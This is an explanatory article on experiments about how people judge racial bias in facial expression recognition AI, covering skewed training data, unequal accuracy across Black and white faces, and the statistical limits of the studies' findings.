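# How people judge racial bias in AI from unequal accuracy across faces: the evidence from online experiments

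## What do unequal accuracy and racial bias mean in a system that reads faces?

Software that reads faces takes a photograph or a frame of video and returns an answer about the person in it, such as their emotion, gender or identity. Engineers build it by machine learning, in which a program works out how to recognise a sad face, for example, from training data, a large set of images that people have already labelled. Most people who later encounter the system never see those images, only what it gets right and wrong. If it fails more often on Black faces than on white ones, they may conclude that it is racially biased. A handful of online experiments have tested how people reach that judgement. The main ones come from Cheng Chen of Oregon State University and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025), which they wrote with Eunchae Jang, reports three experiments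 with 769 participants in all.

These experiments imitate facial expression systems, which label an image of a face with an emotion such as happy or sad. European law places them in a wider category, emotion recognition systems, which Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes as covering AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Gender classification systems sort faces into male and female. Identity-matching systems, commonly known as face recognition, compare a face with stored images to identify the person. The EU AI Act's *Recital 17* uses the term biometric identification.

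Accuracy is easier to define for some of these than for others. A passport photograph either shows the traveller or does not, but a system reads an expression "correctly" when it agrees with the people who labelled the images, and those people often disagree among themselves. In AffectNet, a large collection of web images used to train many expression systems, two annotators gave the same label to only 50.8% of neutral faces and 79.6% of happy ones, as Fan, Xiao and Washington note in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023). Researchers also disagree about whether a face reveals what a person feels at all, and Khan and Stinson review that debate in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025).

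### Gaps in accuracy and gaps in outcome

A performance disparity is a difference in how accurately a system classifies or matches faces of different racial groups. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, also call it performance bias. Suppose an expression system labels 100 white and 100 Black faces:

| Group | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 | 10 | 90% |
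| Black | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The performance disparity is 20 percentage points. The table leaves out what the mistakes were, and that can matter as much as their number. An outcome disparity is a difference in how favourable the results are for each group, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose now that each group has 50 happy and 50 sad faces, and that the software scores job interviews, where a happy label helps the applicant:

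| Group | Happy faces labelled happy | Sad faces labelled sad | Accuracy | All faces labelled happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 90% | 60 of 100 |
| Black | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 90% | 40 of 100 |

The system is equally accurate for both groups, but its mistakes all favor white applicants and harm Black applicants. Outcomes can also differ without any mistakes. If 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants had actually smiled, a perfectly accurate system would have produced the same last column.

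Computer scientists have formal tests for both situations. Demographic parity requires that each group receive a given label equally often, and the second system fails it (60 against 40). Equalized odds is stricter, requiring that happy faces have the same chance of the happy label in every group, and that faces which are not happy have the same chance of wrongly getting it. The second system fails that too, because it recognises every happy white face but only 80% of happy Black ones. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) audits AI models that make decisions from images, and separately scores how often each group gets an adverse result and whether the answer follows from the evidence.

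Real systems make more mistakes on some racial groups than on others. Khan and Stinson ran two expression-recognition models on a racially varied set of faces. Among the faces that the models gave a negative label, such as anger or sadness, 33% of the Black faces were actually smiling, compared with 23.4% of the white faces. They assumed that an unbiased model would produce the white rate for every group, which holds only if all the groups smile equally often in the test images.

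Chen and Sundar define algorithmic bias as an unintended consequence of machine learning in which a model favours the dominant group in society over a minority. Such a model violates group fairness, which they explain as an equal opportunity for positive classification outcomes regardless of race. This definition concerns favourable results, but their mock system differs between the races in accuracy, and labelling a frowning man happy is as much an error as labelling a smiling man sad. The definition also covers only bias against a minority, so a system that failed only on white faces would have a performance disparity without being biased in this sense.

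A person who watches a system mislabel two Black faces and get two white faces right has seen a gap in four results. Estimating the system's true accuracy over all the faces it might meet takes far more than four. Lian and Celiktutan (2025), in *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models*, point out that several published audits ran no statistical test, so some of the gaps they reported may be due to chance. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, did run a statistical test when they tested five expression systems on photographs of children. The systems were right on 61% of images of white children, 60% of images of Black children and 53% of images of South Asian children, but the set included only ten South Asian children, and the team treats that last result as exploratory.

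Unfair treatment is a separate question because it depends on how someone uses the label. The same 20-point accuracy gap is a nuisance in a party-photo filter but a serious wrong in hiring.

### How training data produce a gap

*Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, a Penn State press release on the 2025 experiments, describes a training set in which every happy face is white and every sad face is Black. This is a racial confound, a pattern in which race and emotion go together. A simplified calculation shows why it is harmful.

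Let *m* be +1 if the mouth turns up and −1 if it turns down. Let *r* be +1 if the face is white and −1 if it is Black. The system computes a score, *a·m + b·r*, and answers "happy" if the score is positive. Training sets the weights *a* and *b*. The program computes the score for a labelled face and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In the confounded set, *m* and *r* are equal for every face, so *a* and *b* always get the same nudge. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the system classifies every training face correctly. The data contain no evidence that one of the two clues is spurious.

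For a smiling Black woman, the mouth contributes +*a* and race contributes −*b*. The score is zero, so the system can only guess. Real networks work from pixels rather than two numbers, and if skin tone is easier to detect than the curve of a mouth, *b* becomes larger than *a* and the system classifies her as sad. Sundar says in the Penn State release that race becomes "an important criterion" for deciding whether a face is happy.

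The same system would also label a frowning white man happy. If it relied on race alone and were tested on equal numbers of happy and sad faces from each group, it would score 50% for both groups. A pure confound of this kind therefore creates an outcome disparity, an extreme case of the second table, but need not create a gap in overall accuracy. An accuracy gap is more likely to arise when the training data include too few faces from one group for the program to learn how a smile looks on them.

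Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, compared the two flaws directly. They divided AffectNet into training sets of matched size, skewed each by a known amount, and trained 198 networks. In some sets they changed a group's share across all emotions equally. In others they changed it only within particular emotions, for instance by raising the share of white faces among the happy ones while keeping the other emotions balanced. The networks' answers reflected the skew more strongly when it was within particular emotions than when it was across all of them. The effect was weaker for race than for gender, and it was uneven. On several measures, removing white faces from the happy category changed almost nothing, while making it entirely white doubled the measured bias. An earlier experiment with gender, *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*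 (2022), found recognition gaps of up to 29% under the worst skew, but also a range of mild skew that seemed to do no harm.

Real image collections tend to have a milder skew than a set in which every happy face is white and every sad face is Black. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a very large set of web images, describes the links between race and emotion there as subtle and dependent on which model labeled the faces. The confound between race and emotion should therefore be easier for people to spot in the extreme set than in real data.

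### Does racial balance remove the gap?

The obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of faces from each group. Fan and colleagues tested this by simulation. They repeatedly retrained the same type of network, varying the number of faces from one racial group between none and twice the number from each other group, while keeping the other groups equal in size.

They first used CAFE, a set of photographs of children posing emotions, with five children from each of the other groups. As the chosen group approached parity, its F1-score (a measure that penalises both missed labels and false ones) rose by 27.2 points on average. The demographic parity ratio, which divides the lowest group's rate of receiving a label by the highest group's, rose by 15.7 points. Some of this is unsurprising, because the first training set in the series had no faces from the chosen group. The equalized odds ratio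 improved clearly only in the simulations that varied the number of Latino children.

With AffectNet, at 3,500 images per group, the benefit disappeared. The F1-score stayed around 55% whatever the racial mix, and both fairness ratios stayed flat or fell. Dataset size does not seem to explain the difference, since a run with only 50 AffectNet images per group showed no trend either. That run is weak evidence, though, because its networks averaged an F1-score of 15.2% and had barely learned the task. The difference may instead come from the pictures, which were gathered from the web for AffectNet but posed in the other dataset, or from the labels. Twelve people labelled AffectNet, with only one annotator for most images, and people tend to read expressions less accurately on faces of another race. Balancing the number of images per group does not correct wrong labels. Fan and colleagues also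 had to use software to guess the race of each AffectNet face, and its errors could have obscured a real effect.

Later work on expressions gives more reason to doubt that the racial makeup of the training data alone explains unequal accuracy. All five systems in the audit by Hallmen and colleagues were trained on AffectNet, in which Fan and colleagues estimate that 67% of the faces are white and 7% Black. The systems still read Black and white children's expressions about equally well. The design of the network also affects bias. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) compared six models, and the two most accurate also had the highest bias scores.

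Balanced training data has worked better in the other kinds of system. For gender classification, *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports more even results across races from a balanced training set. For identity matching, *SynthFaces* (2026) reports that a model trained on balanced synthetic faces had an average racial error ratio of 1.097, where 1 means parity, compared with 1.531 for Vec2Face, another source of synthetic faces. In both papers, the more even results came with somewhat lower overall accuracy. By contrast, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that skewed training sets made their expression-reading networks less accurate as well as less fair.

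### How an experiment measures perceived bias

Perceived racial bias is how strongly a person agrees, on a rating scale, that a system favours or disfavours a racial group. It is the person's opinion, which may not match how fair the system is. Chen and Sundar asked participants to rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the AI favoured white people, that it disfavoured Black people, and that it was racially biased. They then averaged the three ratings.

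In a between-subjects experiment, each participant sees one randomly chosen version of the system, and the researchers compare the groups' average ratings. Random assignment should spread suspicion of AI, age, politics and experience of discrimination about evenly across the groups, so the researchers can attribute a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce to the version people saw. Nobody sees two versions side by side, just as in ordinary life. The system is a mock-up, so it has no true accuracy for participants to judge correctly or incorrectly. The researchers choose every label on the screen, and at the end of the 2023 experiment they told participants that no AI had been involved.

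A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed the difference the experimenters created. In a 2023 study, some participants saw training images with correct labels and others saw a set with half the labels wrong. When asked whether the labelling was accurate and free of error, the first group averaged 6.10 and the second 1.77. If those averages had been close, a finding that bad labels did not reduce trust would have meant only that people had overlooked them. The same study used the three statements about racial bias to check whether participants had noticed the system's unequal performance.

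Researchers often express the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their typical spread. Participants who saw the system fail on Black faces gave an average bias rating of 4.07, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.72. Those who saw it succeed on everyone gave an average of 1.70, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Dividing the difference of 2.37 by the typical spread of about 1.35 gives a d of 1.75. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group gives a higher rating than 58% of the lower group when d is 0.2, 79% when it is 0.8, and 96% when it is 1.75. Because d measures only the distance between the groups, it can be large even when neither group's average is high on the scale. Here the higher average, 4.07, is almost exactly the midpoint, where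 a participant neither agrees nor disagrees that the system is biased.

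## Do people notice racial bias in training data, or only in the results?

Some proposals for making AI more transparent would show users the data a system learned from. Chen and Sundar give the example of CrowdWorkSheets, a framework that encourages developers to document how people labelled the training data. If users could also see whose faces the data contain, they might spot a racial imbalance before the system misclassified anyone.

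Chen, Jang and Sundar tested that idea in *Racial bias in AI training data*, using 12 versions of a mock facial expression system, and their results mostly contradicted it. Skewed training images did little to make people think the system was racially biased. People relied instead on its performance, and saw bias when it misread Black faces but read white ones correctly. However, Black participants rated the system as more biased when all the unhappy faces in the training data were Black.

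### What the participants saw

The training images showed Black and white people, sorted into happy and sad faces.

Experiment 1 tested a confound between race and emotion, with happy white faces and sad Black ones. Accounts differ on whether the pattern had exceptions. The Penn State release describes the happy faces as "mostly white" and the sad faces as "mostly Black", but its photo caption uses the word "exclusively". In *PSU study*, a newspaper interview by Rogers, Sundar also describes a dataset with no exceptions.

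Even one exception could change what a machine learns. In the simplified program described earlier, the mouth and the race of the face gain equal weight because they always go together. If the training data also includes one sad white face, the mouth points to the right answer and race to the wrong one, so training strengthens the weight on the mouth and weakens the weight on race. After enough repetitions, the program relies almost entirely on the mouth. A real network has millions of weights and may memorise the odd photograph, then go on using race for everyone else. An exception makes the pattern harder for a human viewer to see.

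Participants did not take the confound between race and emotion as a sign of bias. Chen had presented the same comparison at a conference in June 2024. According to her summary, quoted in Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* (2024), people who saw "Happy Whites" and "Unhappy Blacks" thought their sample was "just as biased" as people who saw a racially balanced sample thought theirs was.

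Experiment 2 tested training data that left out a racial group. Participants saw, for example, only white faces in both the happy and the sad category. Again, most reported no bias. This flaw is arguably harder to spot than the one in the confounded set, where white faces are in one category and Black faces in the other, because viewers have to think of people who aren't shown.

An all-white sample is also weaker evidence that something is wrong than a sample in which all the happy faces are white and all the sad ones are Black. Suppose a page shows four happy and four sad faces, picked at random from a collection that is 67% white and 7% Black, roughly the mix that Fan and colleagues estimated for AffectNet. If race and emotion are unrelated in the collection, all eight faces will be white about 4% of the time, while four happy white faces and four sad Black ones will appear about once in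 200,000 times. A viewer who sees no problem with the all-white page may reasonably guess that it happened by chance. Chance is not a reasonable explanation for the other page, though a viewer might still dismiss it if they suspect that someone chose the pictures for effect.

White participants made up most of the sample in both of these experiments. For experiment 3, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. They reused the earlier training sets and added the reverse of each, which gave five conditions:

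| Condition | Happy faces | Sad faces | What a program could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy white/sad Black | White | Black | A white face is a sign of happiness |
| Happy Black/sad white | Black | White | A Black face is a sign of happiness |
| All white | White | White | Nothing about Black faces |
| All Black | Black | Black | Nothing about white faces |
| No racial confound | Both | Both | Race is no guide to emotion |

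The last column follows from the same simplified program. In the all-white set, every face has the same race, so happy faces raise the weight on race and sad faces lower it by the same amount, leaving it at zero. The program would therefore correctly classify a smiling Black person as happy. It can do this because it receives the shape of the mouth as a ready-made number, which a real network does not.

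The reversed sets make it possible to test, as experiment 1 could not, whether people object to any link between race and emotion or only to one that is unflattering to Black people. If they object to any link, both confounded sets should raise their ratings. Otherwise, only the set with sad Black faces should.

According to Penn State, the researchers asked participants in each experiment whether the system treated every racial group equally. That wording suits the five conditions better than the rating scale from the 2023 experiment because it covers bias against both white and Black people. Two of the scale's three statements covered only bias for white people or against Black people. Someone who saw happy Black faces and sad white ones, and concluded that the system was biased against white people, would answer 1, 1 and 7 on that scale, for an average of 3. Someone equally sure that a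 system was biased against Black people would answer 7 to all three statements.

### What moved the ratings

Most participants began to notice bias only when the system misclassified Black people's emotions while doing well on white people's, according to the Penn State release. This evidence comes from comparing people who saw the system perform unequally with people who did not, so it does not show that anyone changed their mind partway through.

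In the release, Chen says that people rely on the system's performance because they can't detect the confound. She also says that when people see biased performance, they "ignore the training data characteristics". To support the second claim, an experiment would have to find that the training data influence people who have not seen the system work, but not those who have. If the training images have almost no influence even on people who have not seen the system work, then seeing its performance can't be what makes people ignore them. Chen's first explanation therefore fits the results better for most participants.

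Black participants are the most relevant case for her second description, because some training images did affect their ratings. Suppose a Black user sees that all the sad faces in a training set are Black, and then watches the system read ten faces without a mistake. The training data are still a reason for caution, because ten faces are a small sample and may not include the ones the system misreads. If good performance removed users' suspicion, a short, well-chosen demonstration could persuade them to trust a flawed system.

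People who judge the system by its performance do not always conclude from its errors that it is racist. Sundar told Rogers that people notice when the system labels a smiling African American as unhappy, but that many "chalk it up to a one-time failure".

A separate experiment with 597 participants shows that information about training data can affect how people judge an AI system. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) tested cues of racial diversity, either in the training data or in the backgrounds of the people who labelled it. Both cues prompted the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people take a diverse dataset or workforce as a sign that the system will be fair. The more people relied on this shortcut, the fairer they expected the system to be and the more they trusted it.

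The two results are compatible, since a sign of diversity can make people more confident even if a skewed set of pictures doesn't make them less so. People may be readier to take diversity as a good sign than to take its absence as a bad one. If so, developers can earn trust by advertising a diverse dataset but lose little by displaying a skewed one, which is an awkward incentive. But participants also answered different questions, one about whether a system would be fair and the other about whether it had treated groups unequally. A direct test would have to put both kinds of dataset and both questions into one experiment.

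### The exception among Black participants

In experiment 3, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify racial bias, and often only when it involved unhappy images of Black people. If Black participants simply distrusted AI more, they should have given higher ratings in all five conditions, including the balanced one. Their reaction instead depended on the images, which suggests that they saw something in them.

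It is less clear which images they reacted to. The abstract of *Racial bias in AI training data* describes a condition in which all the faces used for unhappy emotions were Black, which fits both the happy white/sad Black set and the all-Black set. The Penn State release suggests the first, since it mentions training data that over-represented Black people for negative emotion. If people reacted only to that set, they may have spotted the link between race and emotion, whereas a reaction to both sets could mean that a row of sad Black faces was enough, whatever the happy faces looked like.

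The release also describes the finding more broadly than the abstract does. According to its opening paragraph, most users missed the bias "unless they were in the negatively portrayed group". That would apply to white people too, and the experiment could test it because some white participants saw the set in which the sad faces were white. The abstract reports a reaction only among Black participants. Being in the group shown as sad may not be enough, and a history of being stereotyped may also matter.

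The finding is less certain because each condition probably had few Black participants. Dividing 769 people evenly among 12 conditions gives about 64 per condition. If half of them were Black, as in experiment 3, each condition had about 32 Black participants. Comparing two groups of 32 can reliably detect only a large difference, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7 or more.

Showing that participants' race matters is harder still. The researchers have to directly compare how much the sad Black faces raise ratings among Black and white participants. Finding a significant increase only among Black participants is not enough, because their change might fall just inside the usual threshold and white participants' change just outside it, with little difference between the two. The direct comparison involves four group averages, each with its own random error. With 32 people in each group, the change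 among Black participants would have to exceed the change among white participants by about one standard deviation to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The number of possible comparisons is another reason for caution. Comparing each of the four skewed sets with the balanced one, separately for Black and white participants, makes eight comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, eight independent comparisons would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive if the training sets had no effect. The true figure is somewhat lower because these comparisons share the balanced groups and so are not fully independent. Researchers can correct for this or specify in advance which comparison they care about. The result is more credible because it has a plausible explanation, but it comes from a single experiment. Repeating the experiment with several hundred Black participants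 would provide much stronger evidence.

The same finding casts doubt on what experiment 1 can reveal about Black participants, because a mostly white sample can show no effect overall even if a minority within it reacts strongly. Suppose Black people made up a tenth of the sample, and the confounded images raised their ratings by 0.7 standard deviations but no one else's. The average for the whole group would rise by only 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

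### How much a missing difference can hide

The main finding is a null result: the ratings of people who saw skewed training images were not clearly higher than those of people who saw balanced ones. How much that rules out depends on the size of the groups. The table gives the chance that an experiment would detect a real difference of a given size, at the usual 5% threshold:

| True difference (Cohen's d) | 64 people per group | 32 people per group |
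|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 88% |
| 1.75 | over 99% | over 99% |

The last row shows the size of the effect that biased performance had in the 2023 experiment. Even an experiment with small groups would almost always detect an effect that large, so the null result is good evidence that training images have a much weaker influence than visible mistakes. It is only weak evidence that they have no influence at all, because with 64 people per group, four experiments out of five would miss a true difference of 0.2.

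Experiments 1 and 3 both included the set with happy white and sad Black faces, so there were two chances to detect an effect. If the true effect were 0.5, two experiments with 64 people per group would both miss it only 4% of the time. If it were 0.2, both would miss it 64% of the time. A moderate effect on the average participant therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible. These figures assume that participants were split evenly among the 12 versions. If the researchers pooled all the versions that had the same training images, their groups were larger and their tests more sensitive.

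A small change in the average rating can come from a sizeable minority of participants. Suppose one person in five notices the confound and therefore rates the system two points higher on a seven-point scale, while the other four don't change their ratings. The average rises by only 0.4 points. If ratings otherwise vary about as much as they did in the 2023 experiment, a comparison of two groups of 64 would find a significant difference only about one time in three, even though one person in five had noticed the confound.

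Two groups can have the same average rating even when their individual answers differ. Ten people who all give a 3, slightly below the midpoint, have the same average as ten people of whom six give a 1 and four give a 6. Nobody in the first group thinks the system is biased, but four people in the second are fairly sure that it is.

A rating of the system only indirectly measures whether someone noticed the pattern in the photographs. To judge the system biased, a participant has to see that the happy faces are white and the sad faces Black, realise that a program might learn race from this, and conclude that the program will treat people unequally. A low bias rating could come from a failure at any of these steps. For example, someone might see the pattern at once but assume that engineers had a way of dealing with it, and so report that the system treats everyone equally.

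Sundar told Rogers that participants thought about whether the faces were happy or sad, and not about their race, which suggests that they didn't notice the racial pattern. Researchers could check this by taking the pictures away and asking participants what race most of the happy faces were. If most people answered correctly but still rated the system as fair, the problem would be their reasoning about machine learning rather than their attention. Pointing out the pattern would help people who had overlooked it, but not people who had seen it and thought it harmless.

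Explaining how algorithms learn may not be enough for the second group. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), an experiment with 716 people that used hiring as its example, telling participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no detectable effect on their views. The experiment tested only a general explanation and did not involve photographs or facial expressions, so it does not show what would happen if someone explained the flaw in a particular dataset while the viewer was looking at it.

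The participants also had nothing to compare their dataset with. A person who saw a balanced set next to a confounded one would probably spot the difference more easily, because race would be the obvious thing that had changed. This limitation matters most for the all-white set, which contains no racial contrast. However, showing both sets would hint that the experiment is about race, and participants may then report the bias they think the researchers are looking for. Showing one set is also closer to ordinary life, since a company that displays its training data is unlikely to put a better dataset beside it. The design is therefore a fair test of whether users would notice a problem unprompted on a product's information page, but a poor test of whether they could find it when asked to look.

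### Did not notice, or cannot notice?

The Penn State release is titled *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, but the experiments do not fully support either the claim that most users failed to identify bias or the claim that they are unable to.

The release reports that most participants indicated that they noticed no bias. Supporting that claim requires a count of individual answers, because a comparison of averages doesn't show how many people gave each answer. That count must also be compared with the count in the balanced condition. Suppose that 25% of the people who see the confounded set answer that the system treats races unequally. If 20% of those who see the balanced set give the same answer, perhaps because they are suspicious of AI in general, then most of the 25% would probably have given it whatever they saw. The images would have changed the answers of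 only about 6% of the people who would otherwise have called the system fair. If nobody who saw the balanced set gave that answer, the same 25% would mean that a quarter of the participants had noticed.

A minority of Black participants who recognised the bias could have produced the group's higher average rating. If three in ten had raised their ratings by three points and the rest had not changed theirs, the average would have risen by 0.9 points, enough to count as a fairly large effect, even though most had missed the bias.

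The participants looked at one set of images, had no stated reason to examine it for racial patterns, and gave their opinion of the system. Their answers show what people tend to do in that situation, but not what they could do with a prompt, a comparison or some practice. The abstract of *Racial bias in AI training data* nevertheless calls the finding evidence of a "significant human cognitive limitation". The results fit a limitation of attention well, since the task directed people's attention to emotion. Showing that people cannot see the pattern even when looking for it would require a different experiment.

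Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that awareness of bias can change. In *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, Chen, Liao and colleagues tested a tool that coaches people to write more inclusive requests to an AI system. Among 344 users, those who received coaching became more aware of algorithmic bias than those who did not. The coached users also found the experience more frustrating, according to a later Penn State release. The tool addressed what users typed, not training images, so the study does not show that coaching would help people spot a racial confound. But it gives a reason to test whether a short prompt, such as a request to compare the happy faces with the sad ones, would be enough to help them spot one.

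## How strong is the effect of seeing a system fail on Black faces?

Chen and Sundar's 2023 experiment with a mock system called Emotion Reader provides the best measurement of how visible mistakes affect people's judgement. People who saw the system fail on every Black face rated it as much more biased than people who saw it make no mistakes. Even so, the average rating from those who saw the failures was close to neutral.

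Chen and Sundar designed the experiment mainly to test whether well-labelled training data makes people trust an AI system, and whether that trust lasts when the system's performance is racially biased. They included the bias ratings only as a manipulation check, which may be why the design has gaps as a study of perceived bias.

### What the participants saw

In July 2022 the researchers recruited 459 people through CloudResearch, an online recruitment service, and paid each $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. They kept 430 participants after removing incomplete and inattentive responses. Of these, 79.5% were white and 7.7% (about 33 people) were Black, so the averages mostly describe how white people judged the system.

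Participants visited a website that introduced Emotion Reader as a tool for detecting facial expressions in social media images. They read that it had been trained on nearly 10,000 faces, which more than 500 volunteers had tagged with one of seven labels, such as joy, fear or neutral. The experiment varied the quality of the labelling (two levels), the source of the labels (four) and the system's performance (three kinds), in a 2 × 4 × 3 design.

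The experiment first varied the source of the labels. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker (someone who does small online tasks) labelling faces. Others saw a labelling tool that they couldn't use, were invited to label three faces themselves, or had to label them before continuing. The invitation didn't work as intended, because 96% of the people who were free to skip the task thought it was compulsory, and all of them did it. The source of the labels didn't affect the main results.

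Next, participants saw a sample of the training data, in which either every label was correct or half were wrong. They rated how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable the data seemed. Only then did some of them see Emotion Reader at work, on two white and two Black faces:

| Version | Participants | White faces correct | Black faces correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No results shown | 146 | – | – | – |
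| Biased | 144 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% |
| Unbiased | 140 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |

The design has 24 combinations, with about 18 people in each. The comparisons between kinds of performance pool people across the other variations, so they use the much larger groups shown in the table.

### How biased did the system seem?

People who saw the biased version gave it an average bias rating of 4.07 out of 7, compared with 1.70 among those who saw the unbiased version (Cohen's d = 1.75). Chance alone is very unlikely to have produced this difference of 2.37 points. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably between about 2.1 and 2.7 points.

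The effect looks especially large because people who saw no mistakes agreed closely with one another. People who saw the biased version agreed less, with a spread of 1.72, and dividing the same difference by that spread would still give a large effect of 1.38.

People who saw the system fail on Black faces gave an average rating statistically indistinguishable from the scale's midpoint of 4, even though the system had been wrong about every Black face and right about every white one, the widest accuracy gap possible with four faces. The large difference between the groups therefore does not mean that people who saw the failures were convinced that it was racially biased.

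Chen and Sundar nevertheless conclude that users "will form a strong opinion" about a system's racial bias even if it fails only once or twice. They connect this with the exemplification effect, in which a few vivid examples influence a general judgement. Chen later made a stronger claim, telling Penn State that "bias in performance is very, very persuasive". The ratings are evidence that opinions changed a lot, but not that users strongly believed the system was biased. The experiment also didn't test the effect of a single failure, since everyone in the biased group saw two.

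The group that saw four correct answers held the stronger opinion. Its average was 2.3 points below the midpoint, a fairly firm rejection of the idea that the system was racially biased. It is odd that these people were so much surer than those who saw two successes and two failures, since four successes are no better a basis for a verdict. They may have been unwilling to accuse a system of racism without any sign of it.

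The average of 4.07 could also hide a split among the participants. Suppose 77% of them gave a rating of 5, mildly agreeing that the system was biased, and the other 23% gave a 1. The average would be 4.08 and the standard deviation 1.68, almost exactly what the researchers found. But if 25% gave a 7 and 75% gave a 3, the average would be 4.00 and the standard deviation 1.73, which is also very close. The published figures are therefore consistent with either three-quarters of the participants or only a quarter thinking the system was biased.

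Some participants may have rated the system's bias near the middle of the scale because four faces are too few to judge a system by. Others could reasonably have blamed its errors on bad labels rather than racial bias, since about half of all participants saw training data with half the labels wrong just before they saw the system get half its answers wrong. Comparing the bias ratings of people who saw good and bad labels would test this, but Chen and Sundar don't report that comparison.

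A different kind of system also received a near-neutral average rating. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model's predictions of whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Participants who received the least information about the model rated its racial fairness at 3.9 out of 7 on average. The pattern was harder to spot than in Emotion Reader, because race was one detail among many in each of the eight profiles they read. Still, 12 of the 28 people in that group mentioned a possible problem with race or gender when they explained their answers, so participants disagreed despite the near-neutral average.

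### Was it the racial gap or just the mistakes?

The biased version of Emotion Reader treated the races unequally, but it was also much less accurate than the unbiased version, with two answers out of four wrong instead of none. Separating these effects would have required a version that got one white face and one Black face wrong, so that overall accuracy was still 50% but did not differ by race.

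With that third version, researchers could separate the effect of mistakes in general from the effect of the racial pattern within the 2.37-point difference. If people who saw equal errors had given an average bias rating of 2.0, mistakes in general would account for 0.3 points and the racial pattern for about 2.1. If they had averaged 3.5, mistakes in general would account for 1.8 points and the racial pattern for less than 0.6.

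The lower figure is more plausible for perceived bias. Someone who saw the system misread one white and one Black face would have little reason to agree that it favoured white people. People who think a system is poor may be more willing to believe other bad things about it, which might still raise the ratings somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, included the kind of control that this experiment lacked. They told 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, about an algorithm that would decide who received a valuable qualification. In one version, the error rate was about 6.4% for every group. In the other, the overall error rate was broadly similar, but the rates differed between groups. For example, the error rate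 was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 14.1% for those listed under "other" races.

The unequal errors lowered perceived fairness by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, a Cohen's d of about 0.27. This shows that people object to unequal errors even when the total number of errors hardly changes. The Emotion Reader effect would not necessarily shrink to the same size with a proper control, because Wang and colleagues described much smaller gaps, used a table of percentages instead of pictures of faces, and asked about the fairness of the whole process. Their table also had no separate figure for Black workers.

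The missing control weakens the claim about trust much more. Chen and Sundar describe cognitive trust as trust that forms when a system shows competence and reliability, and a system that gets half its answers wrong has shown little of either. Even a participant who ignored race would have good reason to trust it less, so the experiment can't show how much of any loss of trust was a reaction to racial bias.

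Unequal treatment can reduce trust by itself, at least when it is severe. Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021), in *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, tested this with a fictional financial adviser app and 489 participants. Everyone first read that users' bank balances grew by 20% a year on average, compared with 10% for people without the app. They then saw separate figures for men and women. The overall average stayed at 20% in all four versions, while the gap between the sexes widened:

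| Version | Men using the app | Women using the app |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 20% | 20% |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% |

Trust was significantly lower than in the no-gap version only when the bias was extreme, meaning that women would have been better off without the app. Willingness to use the app was more sensitive to bias. Only one of the 124 people who saw no gap changed their answer from yes to no, compared with 23 of 121 who saw strong bias and 16 of 122 who saw extreme bias. The experiment varied outcomes between men and women, so it doesn't estimate the effect of errors on Black faces. But the same method would work for Emotion Reader if an experiment kept overall accuracy constant and changed only which group suffered the errors.

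### Leading questions and a missing baseline

Participants rated three statements, that Emotion Reader favoured white people, disfavoured Black people and was racially biased, so they could tell what to look for. Someone who had noticed two mistakes without thinking about the race of the people pictured might have made the connection only on reading the statements. Both groups read the same statements, so the wording alone can't explain why their ratings differed. But it could have widened the gap by prompting people in the biased group to think again about the errors. An open question about the mistakes, asked before any mention of race, would show how many people had already noticed the pattern.

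This problem casts doubt on any claim that people notice racial bias without being prompted. It also makes the near-neutral average more surprising, because the prompt should have raised ratings. It matters less for the trust results, unless participants answered the questions about race before those about trust.

Participants gave very similar answers to all three statements. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, was 0.98 out of a possible 1. A careful participant might agree that the system did worse by Black people in these four cases but think four cases are too few to call it racially biased. Few people seem to have made that distinction, though part of the consistency comes from combining a group that gave low ratings with one that gave higher ratings.

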